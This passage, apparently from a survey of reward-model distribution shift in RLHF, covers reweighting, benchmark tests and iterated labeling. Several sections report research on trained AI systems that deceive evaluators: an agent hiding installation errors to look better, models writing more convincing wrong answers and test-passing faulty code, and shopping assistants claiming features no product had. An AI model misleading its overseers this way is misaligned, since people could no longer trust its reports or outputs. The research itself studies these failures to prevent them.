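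Repeated labeling also brings diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues estimate its benefit by assuming that the constants in their formula stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Under these assumptions, splitting a total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by β_d × d × log k, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. More rounds reduce the damage from moving beyond the data but not the damage from ordinary selection on noise, which recurs with each new reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites later experiments by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining slowed overoptimization but helped less with every round. The results of Aouad and colleagues suggest that larger datasets also bring diminishing returns, since each further nat of movement requires about 2.7 times as much data.

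The two labels that Casper and colleagues chose can be reconciled. New judgments can correct any particular error that a policy exploits, provided people can recognize it. But the corrected model will still have other errors, and the next round of training will favor responses that exploit them.

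## Does predicting judgments still mean measuring quality?

A company that trains a medical chatbot on people's preferences wants it to give correct answers. Preferences serve that purpose only as long as people tend to prefer correct answers to wrong ones, and that tendency can weaken when the responses change, even if people judge each text exactly as before.

### A marker that people start to target

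Medicine has a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, markers that researchers measure because the outcome is slow or expensive to observe. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of cholesterol. Once a long trial shows that cholesterol predicts heart disease, drug makers rush to sell products that lower it. Cholesterol levels then change across the population, and so does cholesterol's response to the treatment in the original trial. Researchers then have to re-estimate that treatment's effect on heart disease.

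On the selection diagram, S points at the marker z, which lies on a path from the treatment t to the outcome o. The formula for the new population is

P*(o | do(t)) = Σ_z P(o | do(t), z) × P*(z | t).

The first factor comes from the old trial, which must have recorded the marker and the disease in the same people. For the second, researchers only need to observe how common each cholesterol level is now among people who take the treatment. Suppose 5% of treated people with low cholesterol develop heart disease, compared with 15% of those with high cholesterol. If 60% of treated people in the trial had low cholesterol, 9% of all treated people in the trial developed the disease. If 80% have low cholesterol now, the formula gives an estimated disease rate of 7%.

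The new weights are right only if nothing unobserved affects both who takes the treatment and their cholesterol, although a second, short experiment on cholesterol alone would remove that requirement. The old disease rates must also hold at each cholesterol level. They would not if, for example, exercise lowers cholesterol and separately protects the heart. Low cholesterol in the trial would then be partly a sign of exercise, and people who get it from a pill would have more heart disease than the formula predicts. The formula conditions on cholesterol, which is a collider on the path S → z ← exercise → o in the graph.

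### The same judgments, but less correctness

Approval is an even weaker marker of correctness. Lowering cholesterol may prevent some heart disease, but approving an answer does nothing to make it correct. The two go together only because both depend on the response:

correctness ← response → approval.

An annotator sees a response's wording, its confidence and some of its mistakes, but its correctness can depend on facts that nobody checks. A change of policy, represented by the selection node S_Y, doesn't affect whether a given text is approved. But the path S_Y → response → correctness stays open when we look only at approved responses, so the share of approved responses that are correct can change.

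Suppose annotators approve 90% of correct answers, 10% of plainly wrong ones and 80% of wrong answers that are persuasive.

| Kind of answer | Approved | Share under old policy | Share under new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Plainly wrong | 10% | 35% | 5% |
| Persuasive but wrong | 80% | 5% | 35% |

Annotators approve 61.5% of all answers under the old policy (54% + 3.5% + 4%), and 88% of the approved answers are correct (54/61.5). Under the new policy, they approve 82.5% (54% + 0.5% + 28%), and 65% of those are correct (54/82.5). A reward model that predicted approval perfectly would pass every test against fresh judgments. The company would see approval rise by 21 points, although the new policy is right no more often.

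Reweighting would give the right figure here too, but the company would need to know the new policy's mix of answers. A blood test can measure cholesterol, but measuring this mix requires telling correct answers from persuasive wrong ones, which the annotators can't reliably do.

Whether training produces such a change depends partly on whether the policy can answer correctly. Suppose the score is the log-odds of approval and an ideal optimizer trains the policy with a KL penalty of β = 0.5. If the old policy had the 60/35/5 mix on every question, training would raise the share of correct answers to 98%, because they score highest. If it instead always answered 60% of the questions correctly and never got the other 40% right, training couldn't add correct answers. On those hard questions, it would multiply the odds of a persuasive error over a plain one by about 1,300, so nearly all the wrong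 answers would become persuasive.

### When evaluators see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes evaluators who see only part of a policy's behavior. An evaluator sees an observation, such as a log file, forms a belief about what happened, and judges by the average value of the possibilities. If what happened fully determines the observation, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons favors the policy that looks best to the evaluator, which may not be the best one.

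In their main example, an agent has installed a graphics driver and can go on to install CUDA, a software package. Suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 11 in total, a visible failure is worth −4, and stopping after the driver is worth 1. The agent can also suppress error messages. A failure hidden this way is worth −5, but its log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after the driver. An evaluator who thinks the two explanations are equally likely values that log at −2, the average of −5 and 1.

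| What the agent does after the driver | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA with errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA with errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |

RLHF would teach this agent to hide its errors. Showing them would look better to the evaluator only if the evaluator were more than 83% sure that a failure had been hidden whenever the log showed no errors.

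Lang and colleagues prove that failures of this kind take one of two forms, or both. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the policy that is actually best, so its apparent value minus its true value is greater. That difference equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so the policy that looks best must have a larger average overestimate, a smaller average underestimate, or both. Lang and colleagues call the larger overestimate deceptive inflation, because the policy gains approval from it. They call the smaller underestimate overjustification, because the policy gives up true value to avoid looking worse than it is. For example, an agent might print a long log that the evaluator would rather not read, just to prove that an installation worked.

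The problem disappears if the evaluator knows exactly which policy produced the answers and reasons perfectly. In the earlier example, the chance that a convincing answer is correct falls from 60/65 = 92% under the old policy to 60/95 = 63% under the new one. An evaluator who knew this would trust convincing answers less. Approval would then keep its meaning, but only because the judgment probabilities changed with the policy, so the old labels would no longer predict them.

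A developer who knew what evaluators believe could try to correct for those beliefs. But Lang and colleagues show that even a perfect model of them, with unlimited comparisons, can leave the true reward undetermined. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so comparisons reveal only an average of the rewards for the two kinds of success. A reward function that strongly favors suppressing errors can therefore fit the comparisons perfectly. When Lang and colleagues gave a learner the correct beliefs in the version above, it still chose to hide errors. It found the best policy in their three other test cases, although they attribute one of those results to luck.

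Evaluators can also misjudge behavior they see in full. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, extend the analysis to someone who reads a whole proof but can't tell whether it is correct. They model beliefs as estimates of features, and show that knowing these beliefs is enough to recover the reward if the beliefs together cover the combinations of features that can actually occur. If evaluators believe that every elegant proof is correct and every clumsy one is wrong, no amount of their feedback can separate the value of correctness from that of elegance.

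### Do trained policies mislead people?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested language models with seven billion parameters before and after RLHF. In one task, the models answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for their choice. In the other, they wrote a program to pass a set of tests, 34 on average.

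For the questions, they trained policies on two reward models, one learned from people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other from general votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human evaluations to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated their evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests.

They then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

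| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. The last column covers only problems that both versions got wrong, so a change in which problems the model could solve doesn't explain the result there. A lack of effort by the evaluators doesn't explain it either, since they spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs and wrote slightly more tests for their programs.

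The trained models' arguments were more consistent, and their invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 27% of the official tests, while the original model's attempt passed 58% but failed the evaluator's first test. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models were correct more often and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

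In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the policy had little chance of answering the questions correctly. The training code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

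Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer policy that could read long texts, and prompted it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. Part of the difference from the original result therefore comes from the newer policy, the reasoning prompt or smaller fixes, which they didn't test separately.

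In a forum version of the critique *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues reply that many developers shorten texts in training, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates people who don't have time to check a long article. But their paper presented the setup as standard practice and didn't mention either choice.

The objection weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but not the finding that readers accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained, even with the passage in front of them. The hypothetical case with hard questions fits both results, because a policy that can't find the right answer can raise its score only by making its wrong answers more persuasive.

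The objection applies less to the programming result. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this and a tight limit on program length explained most of the effect. However, the reward in that setting was a pair of tests, not a learned function. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three settings and didn't rerun the human evaluation. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback.

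### When the policy knows the truth

A policy can also learn to mislead when it has all the facts. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that could always see a table of three products' features and prices, which the customer could not see. A larger language model played the customer and judged the conversations. During training, satisfaction rose while the true value of the customers' choices fell below zero, which is worse than buying nothing. One trained assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none of the three did. Having the facts didn't prevent this because a false answer could please the customer more than the truth.

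*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses got the top satisfaction rating, but empty rhetoric, misleading half-truths, vague wording and unverified claims became more common on a shopping benchmark.

Rewarding models directly for persuasion can make them less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), models trained only to shift a receiver's belief about historical criminal trials relied more on false information and misrepresentation. A reward model fitted to judgments of helpfulness rewards persuasion less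 directly, so these studies don't show how strongly RLHF encourages it.

### Why more votes don't help

New labels can correct the prediction errors that selecting for high reward exploits, but not the annotators' own errors. If 80% of annotators approve a false answer, collecting a thousand more votes will only give a more precise estimate of that approval rate.

Overall approval is no more informative. The new policy in the invented example gets 82.5% approval with 60% of its answers correct. A policy with 91% correct answers and the rest plainly wrong would get the same approval. With enough votes on each answer, a company could separate the answers approved 80% of the time from those approved 90%, but it couldn't tell from the votes that the first group is wrong.

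Tikka and Karvanen (2018), in *Surrogate Outcomes and Transportability*, work out what else is needed when an experiment has measured only a surrogate. In a simple case,

P(o | do(t)) = Σ_z P(o | t, z) × P(z | do(t)).

The experiment supplies the second factor, but the first requires other data that record the surrogate and the real outcome together. Ordinary comparison data record only the judgment, so they don't determine how often approved answers are correct, even in the source distribution.

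Liang and colleagues changed what the label measured by having the simulated customer judge the assistant after learning how the purchase turned out. Satisfaction and true value then rose together. A company could also have experts check a sample of answers, but the sample has to come from the policy in use. Experts who checked the old policy's approved answers would find 88% of them correct, which would be 23 points too high for the new policy.

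## Which shifts cost the most accuracy when measured?

In the earliest direct comparison, changing the responses lowered accuracy more than changing the prompts did. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a public reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant on a dataset in which people had chosen between two summaries of the same text. They created the shifts by machine-translating the prompts, the summaries or both from English into French, Spanish or German, and kept the original human choices as the correct answers.

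| Prompts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, and translating the summaries lowered it by 6.6. Translating both lowered it by 7.9, a little less than the sum, so neither shift made the other's effect larger.

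Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence differs from its accuracy. If a reward model gives its preferred summaries an 80% chance of winning, they should win 80% of the time. LeVine and colleagues grouped the predictions by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap grew when they translated the summaries but shrank when they translated only the prompts.

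They also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random, which let them increase the shift gradually. When they scrambled the summaries lightly, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With heavy scrambling, confidence fell too, and the model ended up better calibrated than on clean text. Low confidence may therefore be a better warning of gibberish than of text that is only somewhat unfamiliar. Translation had about the same effect as scrambling 15% of the words.

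### Robust to prompts, or indifferent to them?

Translating the prompt caused only a small loss of accuracy in the first experiment, perhaps because the reward model made little use of the prompt. Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than LeVine and colleagues expected. One can often guess from the writing which of two summaries people preferred, without seeing the original text.

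The larger loss from translated summaries is also hard to interpret, because people had judged only the English versions. A translator can blur the difference between two summaries or introduce a mistake into the better one. Suppose that translation changed which summary people would prefer in 15% of pairs, and that the reward model predicted the new preferences as well as it had predicted the old ones. Measured against the old labels, its accuracy would be

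0.85 × 72.3% + 0.15 × 27.7% = 65.6%,

almost exactly the measured figure. Translating a prompt doesn't raise this problem to the same degree, since the better of two English summaries is still the better one when the original text is in French.

No one chose the translated summaries for their scores, so the experiment measures the accuracy lost on unfamiliar text, but not the accuracy lost when selection favors responses that the reward model overrates.

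Current reward models' scores depend on the prompt as well as the response. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) scored responses from HelpSteer2, each under its own prompt and under four others drawn at random from the dataset. Across six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a wrong prompt lowered the score by an average of 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations, depending on the model. Responses scored highest under their own prompt 88–99% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

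Some prompts might score higher whatever the response, because training on comparisons leaves all of a prompt's scores free to shift by a constant. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by replacing every response with the same polite stock reply. The original prompt then scored higher only about 20% of the time, so its advantage had come from the match between prompt and response.

The reward models could also distinguish similar requests. Scores still fell by 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations when the original prompt was replaced with a related one, written by a language model, that asked for something else. Rewording the original prompt accounted for at most 5% of the variation in scores. But part of this ability depended on the marker that ends the text. Removing it cut the penalty for a wrong prompt by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the five models that use one.

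A reward model may lower the scores of two competing responses by the same amount when the prompt is wrong, so a large drop doesn't show that the prompt affects their ranking. To learn how much accuracy depends on the prompt, an experimenter has to change the prompt and check which response scores higher.

### Changes that should make no difference

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) ran such tests on RewardBench, a public benchmark in which each prompt comes with a winning and a losing response. They altered the texts in 28 ways that should not change which response wins. The table gives the average drop in accuracy for some of these changes across the seven reward models they tested that output a score.

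| Change | Texts altered | Test questions | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each letter moved 13 places along the alphabet, with instructions for decoding | Prompt | All | 26 points |
| Winning response pasted before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | Prompt | All | 20 points |
| Paraphrase by a language model | Prompt and responses | All except mathematics and code | 12 points |
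| Answer formats swapped between the two responses | Responses | Mathematics | 10 points |
| Variable names shortened and spaces removed | Responses | Python code | 5 points |

These reward models clearly depended on the prompt, since enciphering it lowered their accuracy far more than translating it had lowered the OpenAssistant model's. Shifting the letters by only two places, a cipher much rarer in language models' training text, lowered accuracy by 30 points.

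The drop in accuracy varied widely between models. With the 13-place cipher, it ranged from 5 to 64 percentage points, and the worst-affected model fell from 92% to 28%, far below the 50% it would get by guessing. Perhaps many of the worse responses look better than the correct choices to a reader who can't tell what the question was. For example, a refusal is a good response to a request for someone's passport number but a poor one to most other questions.

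The table doesn't show that prompt shifts generally reduce accuracy more than response shifts, because enciphering a prompt is a much harsher change than tidying code, and the changes apply to different questions. Wu and colleagues also reused the original labels. They checked samples of the paraphrases by hand, but a paraphrase can still improve one response more than the other, so the original label may no longer be right.

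Swapping answer formats gives the clearest evidence that a reward model relies on a shortcut. In the benchmark's mathematics questions, every correct response puts its final answer in a box and every wrong response puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one reward model's accuracy from 95% to 73%, although the reasoning and the answers stayed the same.

A reward model can lose less accuracy under a shift partly because it was less accurate to begin with. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. On the harder chat questions, its accuracy dropped by an average of 8.7 points across all the changes, compared with 16.6 for an ordinary model. More than half of that difference came from lower accuracy on the unaltered questions, which was 66.4%, down from the ordinary model's 70.6%. Accuracy on the altered questions rose from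 54.1% to 57.7%.

### Moving to another dataset

For their response shift, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the new Llama 3 responses by the same protocol that produced the original UltraFeedback labels. They therefore didn't have to rely on old labels that might no longer apply.

Their purpose was to compare ordinary, explicit reward models with the implicit reward in direct preference optimization. That method fits no separate reward model, but its trained policy implies a reward:

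implicit reward = β × log( probability under the trained policy / probability under the reference policy ).

On new comparisons from the training dataset, the explicit reward model and the implicit reward were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate over 90% of the time, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. The implicit reward was also less accurate when Lin and colleagues changed only the prompts or only the responses.

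This difference affected the policies too. Lin and colleagues used each reward model to pick the better of a policy's new responses, then retrained the policy on those choices. Both policies started with a length-adjusted win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4. After two rounds of retraining, the rate rose to 13.9% with the explicit model and 11.1% with the implicit reward.

These results show that the type of reward model matters under either shift, but they don't establish which shift reduces accuracy more. The prompt test used summaries judged by people and the response test used general questions judged by GPT-4, so a difference between the two drops in accuracy could be due to the task or the judge.

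A much larger set of tests comes from *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, which studies whether a large model can learn from a smaller model's labels. For comparison, it also trained large reward models on each dataset's original labels. The table shows how accurate the 8-billion-parameter Llama versions of these models were on three helpfulness datasets.

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic's helpfulness data | Tested on UltraFeedback |
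|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The HelpSteer3 model's accuracy falls by 18.4 points when it is tested on Anthropic's data. Part of that drop occurs because Anthropic's test is harder. A model trained on Anthropic's data gets only 72.6% there, which is 6.7 points below the HelpSteer3 model's accuracy on its own data. The other 11.7 points come from training on HelpSteer3 instead of Anthropic's data.

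Training on a different dataset from the one used for testing lowered accuracy by an average of 5.2 points across six helpfulness or harmlessness datasets and two model families. With the standard training method, replacing the original labels with a smaller model's labels lowered accuracy by a further 1.2 points. In these tests, where the comparisons came from mattered more than whether a weaker model had labeled them.

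According to the study, prompts, responses and labeling all changed together. By its measurements, prompts average 565 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic's helpfulness data, while preferred responses average 389 and 56. In Anthropic's data, annotators only picked the better response. In HelpSteer3, several people graded each comparison, and in UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated the responses. Any of these differences could explain the 11.7 points.

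### Errors that pairwise accuracy misses

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine the constant added to all of that prompt's scores. This constant matters when a company scores a large pool of responses to different prompts and keeps, say, the top 30% as training data.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested the use of reward scores to select responses across different prompts in HelpSteer, where people rated four responses to each prompt from 0 to 4. From every score, they subtracted the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt. This doesn't change the ranking within a prompt, but it lowered the average rating of the selected responses for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The two largest falls were in models trained only on comparisons. Their training objective doesn't determine the constant added to all scores for a given prompt, but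 that constant still helped identify which prompts had good responses.

Another test compared two versions of a small model trained on people's ratings. One version learned both how a prompt's responses differed and how good they were on average, while the other learned only the differences. The second version was slightly more accurate on pairs (76.1% versus 75.3%), but the responses it selected had a lower average rating (3.23 versus 3.35). Choosing between them by pairwise accuracy would therefore have meant picking the worse one for filtering data.

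Fixed thresholds also behaved differently on a new dataset. For five of the six larger reward models, a threshold that accepted 30% of responses in one half of HelpSteer accepted 46–60% of those in HelpSteer2. The increase may reflect more good responses in HelpSteer2 rather than errors by the reward models, since the accepted responses had similar average ratings in both datasets. However, different people rated the two datasets.

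### Choosing test cases by disagreement

An ordinary test set may contain few of the responses on which a reward model makes large errors. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, looked for such cases by comparing reward models with each other. They took 1,000 prompts, rewritten so that the reward models were unlikely to have seen them, and collected five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models. For each of the 45 possible pairs of ten reward models, they selected the ten comparisons on which the two models' score gaps differed most. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the resulting 450 comparisons.

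The best reward model agreed with the judge 91.6% of the time and the worst 24.9%. The worst, a Skywork model based on Llama 3.1, ranks much higher on RewardBench 2. The OpenAssistant model from the translation experiment came eighth, with 36.7%.

These percentages measure how often each reward model agreed with the judge when it disagreed with another reward model, not its accuracy on new prompts. Exactly one model in each disagreement matches the judge, so a gain for one is a loss for the other. The ten agreement rates average 49.9%. A rate of 25% means that the judge disagreed with the model in three quarters of these cases, not that the model would misjudge three quarters of ordinary comparisons.

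The choice of comparisons also depends on how the scores are scaled. Luo and colleagues set each model's lowest score to 0 and its highest to 1, so one extreme score can shrink the gaps between that model's other scores. Still, the ranking changed little when they repeated the experiment with other prompts and responses.

Most of the disputes had a clear answer. On a sample of 200 comparisons, the majority verdict of three language researchers matched Claude's 94.5% of the time. Differences in taste can therefore explain only a small part of the disagreement between reward models, at least by these researchers' standards. In some of the cases Luo and colleagues examined, reward models gave the higher score to a short answer when the question called for a fuller explanation.

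This search resembles policy training more closely than translation does, because the reward models' own scores determine which responses they evaluate. But training optimizes against those scores much more strongly, because a policy can generate whatever response its reward model overrates, while this search could choose only from five existing responses to each prompt.

### An experiment that separates the factors

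Some narrower experiments change only one factor at a time. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied only how often two features of the responses conflicted in training, and Zhou and Li's RMGAP changed the prompt but kept the same responses. Neither experiment collected new human votes. A new labeling criterion may cause the largest measured drop in accuracy. Siththaranjan and colleagues found a 23-point gap between reward models trained on helpfulness and on harmlessness, although the prompts also differed.

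An experimenter could separate the factors by training a reward model in one setting and testing it on every combination of old and new prompts, chatbots and judges. Suppose the old setting has everyday prompts, an old chatbot and contractors as judges, while the new one has tax prompts, a new chatbot and accountants. Both chatbots answer both sets of prompts. Both groups then judge random samples of all the answers, following the same instructions. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells, each with its own labels.

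The cell with tax prompts, the old chatbot and contractors measures how much accuracy falls when only the prompts change. The cells that replace only the chatbot or only the judges measure the drop from each of those changes, and the cells with several changes show whether the shifts make one another worse. Adding a change of instructions as a fourth factor would bring the number of cells to 16.

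Some cells will be harder than others whatever reward model is used. If the new chatbot's answers are all good and people split 60 to 40 on every pair, no reward model can match more than 60% of individual votes. The experimenter should therefore also fit a reward model to each cell's own labels and test it on held-out votes from that cell. The accuracy lost to the shift is that model's accuracy minus the original model's on the same votes.

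The experiment would be feasible with 8,000 independent votes, or 1,000 per cell. At an accuracy of around 70%, that would be enough to estimate the original model's average loss from each factor to within about 2 points, because each estimate compares 4,000 votes with another 4,000. Estimating with the same precision whether one factor increases the loss from another would take about 4,000 votes per cell, or 32,000 in total.

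Measuring the effect of optimization requires responses from two more policies. The first is trained on the scores of the reward model being tested. The second is trained to the same KL divergence on another reward model, fitted to separate labels from the same source. The tested model may score the second policy's responses wrongly because they are unfamiliar or because the two reward models share a bias. If it overrates the first policy's responses by more, the extra error comes from selecting for mistakes that arose by chance in the tested model's training.

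People should also compare the trained policies' responses with the old policy's. If a trained policy flatters the user in every response, its reward model may overrate all of them equally, and comparing them with each other won't reveal the error. Comparing them with the old policy's responses could show, for instance, that the reward model predicts the new responses will win 95% of the time when people choose them only 60% of the time.

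## What can be done about each kind of shift?

A remedy that works for one kind of shift can be useless against another.

| Problem | Remedy | What the remedy needs |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of annotators changes | Reweight each group's votes | Records of the traits that matter, and the target's mix |
| The reward model can't fit old and new responses at once | Give more weight to old comparisons that the new policy might produce | Enough such comparisons |
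| The policy exploits accidental errors, or the labeling criterion changes | Collect new labels | Annotators who can recognize a bad response |
| The reward model relies on features that merely accompany quality | Match the settings' representations, or ask annotators for reasons | The same preferences in both settings, or accurate reasons |
| Some group or mechanism is missing from the source | Calculate a range | A correct causal graph, and a small enough gap |
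| The reward model can't be trusted on new responses | Keep the policy close to the old one | An old policy that is already acceptable |

The company can randomize prompts and record annotators' traits only while it is collecting the old data. It can apply the other remedies later, once it knows what the shift is.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues write θ* for the parameters that best fit the new policy's responses. A misspecified reward model fitted to the old responses generally does not converge to θ*, even with unlimited data. The policy then keeps learning from the wrong reward and may never reach the best policy.

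For the readers who like 400-word answers, the two fits slope in opposite directions. When the old policy writes 100 to 300 words, the best straight line rises by about one point per hundred words. When a policy writes 500, 600 or 700 words equally often, the best line falls by about one point per hundred. Neither line is right for all lengths, but each ranks its own policy's answers correctly.

In principle, the company can find the second line without any new labels. It multiplies the loss on each old comparison by W, the density ratio for the pair of responses, so that comparisons the new policy would produce more often count for more. The full ratio also contains the probability of the prompt and the judgment probability, but these cancel because a diagram with S_Y as its only selection node assumes they are the same in both settings. If the annotators or their instructions changed too,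 these weights would be wrong.

Theorem 1 of Ackermann and colleagues limits how far the weighted fit can fall short. With probability at least 1 − δ,

excess loss ≤ 4 × W_max × R_N + W_max × C × √( 2 × log(2/δ) / N ).

The excess loss is the fitted model's loss on the new policy's comparisons minus the loss of θ* on them. N is the number of old comparisons, C the largest possible loss on one of them, and W_max the largest weight. R_N, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the reward model's family of functions can fit random noise. For ordinary parametric models, R_N and the whole bound shrink to zero as N grows.

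The largest weight, W_max, multiplies both terms. With 100,000 comparisons, a largest loss of 5 and 95% confidence, the second term is 0.04 without weights (W_max = 1). If the new policy makes some responses 10 times as probable, a pair of them has a weight of 100, and the term rises to 4.3, close to the largest possible loss. Reducing it to 0.04 again would take a billion comparisons, 10,000 times as many.

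That bound is a worst case, but the earlier effective-sample calculation shows that reweighting must fail once the policy has moved far enough. In the length example, the old policy writes each length from 500 to 700 words once in a million answers. A pair of such answers would have a weight of about 10¹¹, but the chance that 100,000 old comparisons contain even one such pair to reweight is about one in a million.

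Reweighting also can't correct chance errors in the old labels. In the earlier example of 100 equally good openings, the luckiest won 75% of its 25 comparisons. Once a policy adopts that opening, reweighting gives those 25 comparisons more influence, but the opening still wins 75% of them. Theorem 1 doesn't cover this problem because its proof treats the weights as fixed in advance, whereas in training they depend on a policy that learned from the same labels.

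### What the experiments with weights show

An exact correction would require a new reward model after every update of the policy, which would take too much computing. Ackermann and colleagues therefore work in stages:

1. They fit a reward model to the old comparisons and train the policy on it for 100,000 samples.
2. They calculate how probable the current policy makes each old response, and refit the reward model with the resulting weights.
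3. They train the policy on the new reward model, with a KL penalty that now measures distance from the current policy instead of the original one.

They can then repeat the second and third steps. The table shows how often the trained policies' responses beat the reference responses in each dataset. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model judged the responses and had also labeled the training comparisons.

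| Task and policy | Standard training | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The staged method won in every row, though by much less on chat than on summaries. Only the first row averages several runs. In the third row, direct preference optimization scored 64.8%, far above standard reinforcement learning, so part of the gain may be due to a weak baseline. With GPT-4.1 nano as both labeler and judge, the 1-billion-parameter summarizer improved from 57.0% to 70.4%.

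It is much less clear that the weights caused these gains. To keep a few comparisons from dominating, Ackermann and colleagues used a variant of the ratio that can't exceed 10, then raised it to the power 0.001. As a result, no comparison could count more than about 0.2% above its unweighted value, and a pair that had become half a billion times less probable counted only about 2% less. The reward models in the later stages were fitted to almost the same data as the first, with almost the same weights.

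A single-run comparison on summaries points to a different cause. Standard training scored 59.6%. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty, while keeping the original reward model, raised this to 67.5%. The full method scored 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Results for the same method varied by 2 or 3 points between runs, so the two-stage method's 1.1-point gain over moving the reference point alone could be due to chance. Refitting may also help simply because a new reward model makes different accidental errors. Refitting with equal weights could test this, but the paper doesn't report such an experiment.

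They did use full weights in a toy problem with a two-dimensional action in place of text. The reward model was too small to represent the whole reward, but the policy still got close to the best possible result in three stages, while standard training stalled. So reweighting can work when the policy changes little enough that the old data still covers it, but the experiments on language models are better evidence for training in stages than for reweighting.

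### New labels on the policy's own responses

New labels can cover responses that the old dataset lacks. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes a procedure that alternates between sampling from the current policy and updating the reward estimate. New labels also don't share the old labels' chance errors, so if annotators compared the lucky opening another 25 times, it would win about half of those comparisons.

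Unlike weights, new labels can handle a change in how people judge, if the target's own annotators supply them under the new instructions. But labels become outdated as the policy changes, so companies collect new ones in rounds.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of training with a 410-million-parameter policy and much smaller reward models. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model labeled the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts in place of people. This larger model also provided the true score, which in the first round fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from the original. After four rounds, the policies that restarted from the original each time still scored above zero, even at large distances.

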